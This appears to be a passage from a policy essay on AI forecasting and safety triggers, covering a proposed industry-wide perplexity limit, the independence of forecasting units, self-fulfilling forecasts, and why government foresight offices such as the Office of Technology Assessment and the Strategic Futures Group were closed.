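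A trigger also depends on a forecast, because the organisation needs time to respond. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and a government wants it ready before AI can do software tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, as it recently has, it will grow about 23-fold while the safeguard is being built. The government would therefore have to start when AI can do 7-hour tasks, a point the best models have already passed. If the length doubles every seven months, which is GO-Science's figure, it would grow about sixfold, and the government could wait until AI can do 27-hour tasks.

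Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years, and policy changed little in response to any single milestone. They think thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Their warning is compatible with their own proposals if a trigger only obliges officials to meet and reconsider, but officials can easily meet without changing anything. That may be acceptable for a slow-moving question about employment, but there is a stronger case for agreeing in advance on the action as well as the trigger when a model could help make a pathogen.

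### Triggers in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies' safety policies commit them to adding specified safeguards before going further if a model reaches a specified dangerous ability. The companies use tests to find out when this happens, so they don't need to predict the date, but forecasts still help them decide how often to test and how large a safety margin to leave. In 2025, Anthropic's policy included informal forecasts for this purpose, Google DeepMind's didn't explicitly include any, and OpenAI's mentioned forecasting only in passing.

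The thresholds differ between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A company can also rewrite its own policy. According to Mengesha and colleagues, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify. This is understandable, because a company that stops alone falls behind and may not make the world safer. But it means that a government preparing for a crisis can't assume a company will stop when its own tests give worrying results.

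### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit shared by all the companies would deal with part of that problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing one on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each word fragment. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

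Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair complaint about any limit without a number, but Pachocki's measure was meant to supply one.

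Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because a company can measure it before it has finished training a model, and because it keeps falling long after models have reached top scores on ordinary tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to a limit on computing power. A computing limit would miss the gains that companies keep making with the same computers.

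Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but described drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, uses the published figures to show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

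In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a limit would put more effort into everything the limit doesn't cover. Halving the speed could still be valuable if it gave safety researchers twice as long.

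Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also conclude that a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. They object that companies could game perplexity, for example by building a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its rivals, and so stay within the limit, but it could still be extremely capable. They also point out that Pachocki had already acknowledged that companies are hard to compare and that progress also happens outside pretraining. The two companies therefore disagree less about the facts than about how far to rely on one number. Placing outside evaluators in the companies, as Kaplan suggests, would help with measurement and cheating, but someone would still have to decide which results should require a company to stop.

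Faster progress also shortens the time to prepare that a fixed limit gives. At the rate OpenAI's results were improving before February 2026, a limit set 0.02 below the current loss would have given everyone about eleven months. At the rate since then, it would give them less than seven weeks.

### Evidence of changed decisions

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies. It doesn't name any policy that changed as a result. Its health case study describes how the department adapted the scenarios, but not what the department did differently afterwards. No government appears to have used Mengesha and colleagues' ratings yet, which is unsurprising for a pilot from the summer of 2026.

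Older capability lists provide clearer evidence that scenarios influence plans, though not that they improve them. The US Department of Homeland Security derived its list of what emergency services should be able to do from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues report that this selection skewed the list towards terrorism, and that the same scenarios were still shaping it long after the threats had changed.

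Stress tests have worked better in bank regulation. In 2009 the Federal Reserve estimated how 19 large American banks would cope with a deeper recession, and required ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The regulator had the power to make banks act on the results, whereas a department that stress-tests its own policy can ignore them. Bank losses can also be estimated from balance sheets and past recessions, so the example is weaker evidence about stress tests for unprecedented risks.

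Triggers have probably changed at least one decision at an AI company. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its policy had specified safeguards of this kind in advance. However, adding them was a much smaller burden on the company than stopping would have been.

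The Rupture Brief reports that, according to Altman and Brockman, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". The pause came two months before Pachocki proposed the shared limits, so it is evidence that a leading company can stop, but not that a perplexity limit would make it stop.

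## Can a forecasting unit stay independent, and why are so many closed?

An AI company usually employs the people who judge whether one of its models has reached a trigger in its safety policy. They can test the model months before outsiders see it, and they know which decision depends on the result. But their employer may lose money if they find that the model needs more safeguards. Any forecasting unit inside an organisation has some version of this problem, because being inside gives it both its access and its conflict of interest.

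### Access or independence

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Some of their evidence comes from AI testing. OpenAI funded the development of the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The model Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Both cases concern test scores, but forecasters extrapolate from such scores, so a biased score can bias the forecast too.

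The same review also makes a good case for insiders. The most informative evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from productivity figures and records of code changes, which only the companies have. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best able to track this, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would be far less reliable. But companies hesitate to share the figures because of competitors and regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest standard formats for the records and perhaps a trusted consortium to pass them to independent evaluators. Insiders would then measure the speedup and outsiders would make the forecasts. This seems sensible, although the outsiders would still have to trust the measurements.

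An employer can mislead the public by choosing which studies to publish, even if the unit writes nothing false. Suppose a company's unit is equally likely to reach a reassuring or a worrying conclusion, and the company publishes 90 percent of the reassuring studies and 30 percent of the worrying ones. Out of 100 studies, it publishes 45 reassuring and 15 worrying, so three quarters of what outsiders read is reassuring. Of the 40 studies it withholds, 35 are worrying. If the company had to announce each study before starting it, outsiders could at least see how many were missing.

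Employers can also put pressure on forecasters who leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested shares, and dropped the condition.

Working outside doesn't guarantee independence either. A research group that gets most of its money from one foundation has reasons to avoid conclusions the foundation would dislike. Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

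### When a forecast changes the event

Reflexivity, the effect of a published forecast on the events it describes, makes independence harder still, because even a forecaster with no employer can influence the outcome. Moore's Law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. By the 1990s the American chip industry was using the trend as the baseline for its shared technology plans. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The forecast can't have been the only cause, since smaller transistors also had to be physically possible.

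A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by late January 2015, or 1.4 million allowing for unreported ones. Governments sent money and troops and set up treatment centres, and people changed how they buried the dead. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 29,000 reported cases. The projection was part of the case for a bigger response, but it was probably also too high to begin with, and nobody can say exactly how much of the difference was due to the response and how much to the initial overestimate.

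This creates a conflict between being accurate and being useful. Suppose a disaster is 40 percent likely if nobody reacts, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough action to lower the risk by half a point. If p is the published probability, the real one becomes

0.40 − 0.5p

A forecaster who publishes a risk of 40 percent lowers the actual risk to 20 percent and looks alarmist, while one who publishes 20 percent leaves it at 30 percent and looks complacent. Only a forecast of about 27 percent (0.40/1.5) matches the risk that results, but that risk is higher than the 20 percent that follows from publishing 40 percent.

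The forecaster can avoid the conflict by publishing a conditional forecast, as the American agency did, such as "40 percent if governments take no new action", which is honest and still alarming. However, news reports tend to drop the condition, and nobody can score the forecast if governments do act.

With AI, even the direction of a forecast's effect is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts bring in money and talent, which may speed up development, but also signal to regulators that the matter is urgent. Officials who read AI 2027 might conclude that they need to win a race with China or to prevent one.

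### Why keep a forecast private?

Some forecasts reveal the information they are based on. An AI company that published when it expected to reach a new capability would tell competitors how its research was going, and a government that published a precise chance of invasion might reveal what its spies had learned. A detailed scenario about an engineered virus could help someone make one. Staff also find it easier to be frank when forecasts are private, for example about the chance that their employer's main project will fail.

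But private forecasts are easier to shelve, and outsiders can't check how accurate they were. A unit could partly address this by giving a dated copy of every forecast to an outside body, which would open them after an agreed number of years. The unit would have to include them all, because an organisation that could choose which to open would choose the ones that came true. The opened forecasts would eventually show whether the unit deserved its access, though too late to help anyone judge the advice when it was given.

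Privacy has another cost, which is that few people outside will know what the unit did when somebody proposes to close it.

### Congress's technology office

The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on science and technology from 1974 to 1995, under a board split equally between the two parties. Congress stopped funding it after Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections. Republicans called it wasteful, and critics also complained that its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work. Republicans may also have closed it because they considered it hostile to their interests, but this is disputed. In the 1980s the office had published sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme. But those studies were several years old when the office closed, and a new majority that had promised to cut spending had an obvious reason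 to start with Congress's own budget.

Two other congressional agencies, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, took on some of the old office's work, and members have repeatedly tried to bring the office back. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes the latest bill, which a Republican and four Democrats introduced in late October. It would create a Congressional Office of Technology that must answer questions within two weeks. Its staff could come on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. The deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness, but a two-week answer can't replace a long study, and staff who leave after a year won't be there when their forecasts resolve. The bill doesn't specify any funding, and earlier bills like it did not advance.

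### Two governments' forecasting platforms

The US intelligence agencies' prediction market ended in 2020, apparently without a public explanation. Samotin and colleagues' interviewees were explaining why such projects struggle in general, but the obstacles they described make the lack of a user a likely cause. There is no sign that the market's forecasts had offended anyone.

Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year. They used only public information to answer questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, and the site ranked them by accuracy. That averages about eight forecasts each, but only around 200 people took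 part regularly, so a small share of members probably made most of the forecasts.

In February 2023 the platform was still running, with 2,000 forecasters, under the official responsible for standards in British intelligence assessment. INFER (2023), an American platform that grew out of CSET's Foretell, announced that members of both platforms would forecast the same questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. This could have shown whether government staff forecast better than the public, but no results seem to be available.

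By 2026 the British government had closed Cosmic Bazaar, its internal forecasting market, apparently without publishing a reason. Low use by decision makers is at least as plausible an explanation as the loss of a patron, though there is little public evidence for either. The possible patron was Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the prime minister who had endorsed Tetlock's book and hired a superforecaster to work in Downing Street. But The Economist doesn't say that he sponsored Cosmic Bazaar, and the platform stayed open for more than two years after he left in November 2020.

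Part of the American work continued outside the classified network through INFER, which supported the US government and later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It was a research institute with no single decision maker to advise, but it did a lot to establish existential risk as a subject. Its staff also helped run the 2016 survey of AI researchers. The university closed it on 16 April 2024, saying only that it did so after considering how best to organise its research.

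According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, blamed a clash between a fast-moving institute and a slow bureaucracy. In his final report on the institute, he wrote that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into its account, even though the funder and the university had already approved the grant. He also admitted that the institute had neglected its relations with the rest of the university.

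Some people instead linked the closure to a racist email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023. The email can't explain a freeze that began in 2020, though it may have made the faculty less willing to lift the freeze. Open Philanthropy had promised more than £10 million in 2018, so money wasn't the obstacle. The research continued elsewhere, partly at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had left the university in 2021.

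### Two American closures in 2025

The Office of Net Assessment had compared American military power with that of other countries since 1973, often looking 20 to 30 years ahead. On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff to other jobs and cancelled its contracts, according to a memo described in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus on national security challenges (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025). The office cost $10 million to $20 million a year, at most 0.0024 percent of the Pentagon's budget of about $850 billion.

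Others think politics played a part. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points to a social media post the next day in which the Pentagon accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". An academic who had contracts with the office had also been an FBI informant during the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign, so the complaint was about a contractor rather than any forecast. Andrew Krepinevich, who used to work in the office, argues in a defence of it published by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, that its value came from independence and a willingness to challenge conventional wisdom.

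The office has since returned in a weaker form. *Office of Net Assessment*, an online encyclopedia entry, cites a Washington Post report of October 2025 that Hegseth had restored but downgraded it. The entry adds that its budget is smaller. Yet a list of officials that the Department of Defense (2026) published in August still records both the office and its director's post as disestablished. The list covers senior positions and includes another that had only been lowered in rank, so most likely the office exists but its director no longer advises the defence secretary directly.

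The Strategic Futures Group was part of the National Intelligence Council. Its main job was to produce *Global Trends*, a public report that American intelligence had published every four years since the late 1990s. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the group in August 2025. The *Fact Sheet* from her office, ODNI, says that the group had neglected its purpose and that its draft for 2025 broke professional standards to promote political aims at odds with all of the president's national security priorities.

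Former officials told the New York Times that the report's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever had a political agenda. Gabbard's office didn't quote the passages it objected to, so outsiders can't judge its claim that the report's methods were bad. But the office also faulted the report for not matching the president's priorities, which a long-range forecast isn't supposed to do, and this makes it hard to believe that method was the only concern.

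There is no sign that anyone has revived the group. ODNI's public *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) looks mainly at the next year. Gabbard also told IARPA, which had funded the tournament that produced superforecasters, to put near-term problems ahead of long-term ideas. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that the acting director removed roughly 50 more staff in under a week in June 2026. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that such firings teach analysts to keep quiet. This is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of the warnings analysts never wrote down.

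### Singapore and Finland

Other governments have kept their units for decades. Officials in Singapore's defence ministry took up scenario planning in the late 1980s, learning partly from Shell. The prime minister's office set up its own scenario team in 1995 and the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. The centre continued after Peter Ho, the civil servant who did most to promote this work, retired as head of the civil service in 2010.

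Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs from several parties. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The committee doesn't have to find a user for its work, because its members are the decision makers.

Tuomo Kuosa's *Practising Strategic Foresight in Government* (2011), a comparison of Finland, Singapore and the European Union, describes a centralised system in Singapore and one in Finland that spreads the work over many bodies. In *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world*, a 2021 comparison for GO-Science, the School of International Futures treats lasting foresight as depending on people, habits and procedures across a government rather than on a single office. A unit whose work feeds into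 several ministries is presumably harder to remove. But both comparisons mostly covered governments already known for foresight, so they can't show how many others organised it in the same ways and later abandoned it.

A fixed schedule hasn't always been enough to protect forecasting work. *Global Trends* had one too, with an edition every four years. The Office of Technology Assessment was established by law, had a bipartisan board and did studies that committees requested, but Congress closed it by cutting off its funding. Singapore's record may also owe less to the design of its centre than to its politics, because the same party has governed since 1959 and no incoming government has inherited the centre from its opponents. Finland is a better test because its coalitions change often and the committee has survived.

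### Which explanations fit the closures?

In the table, "stated" means the people who closed the unit gave the reason listed, and "alleged" means others gave it. "Likely" means the reason is a judgement from indirect evidence.

| Closed unit | Patron or political protection lost | Unwelcome findings | No visible user | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | likely | alleged | little sign | stated |
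| US intelligence prediction market | unknown | little sign | likely | unknown |
| Cosmic Bazaar | little sign | little sign | unknown | unknown |
| Future of Humanity Institute | little sign | little sign | little sign | little sign |
| Office of Net Assessment | likely | alleged | unknown | little sign |
| Strategic Futures Group | likely | stated in part | little sign | stated for the wider reorganisation |

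Cost alone does little to explain why these units are closed. Gabbard's office gave a savings figure for each of four other bodies it was cutting or merging, but none for the Strategic Futures Group. Still, a low cost doesn't protect a unit, because few people will fight over $10 million.

The departure of an individual patron is also a poor explanation for the closures. Andrew Marshall directed the Office of Net Assessment from 1973 until January 2015, and the office lasted another ten years. A change of political control fits better, since all three of the American offices that closed in 1995 and 2025 did so within a year of the other party taking over. The evidence that unwelcome findings led to closure is clearest for the Strategic Futures Group, and the evidence for lack of a user is clearest for the prediction market. None of the four explanations fits the Future of Humanity Institute,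 which fell out with its host over administration. OpenAI's recent changes of futurist and of team don't help much in choosing among the explanations, because Joshua Achiam gave no specific reason for leaving.

Six closures can't establish a cause, especially since they are on the list because they closed and people noticed. Small offices of every sort close quite often. If a typical one had a 4 percent chance of closing in any year, about 44 percent (0.96²⁰) would last 20 years, and more than half would close without any special hostility to forecasting. Nobody seems to have worked out whether forecasting units close faster than other offices of the same size, such as statistics or speechwriting teams.

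The list of survivors is no more reliable. Until March 2025, anyone comparing lasting units with failed ones would have counted the Office of Net Assessment, then 51 years old, as a success. They might have recommended copying its small staff, its secrecy and its direct access to the defence secretary.
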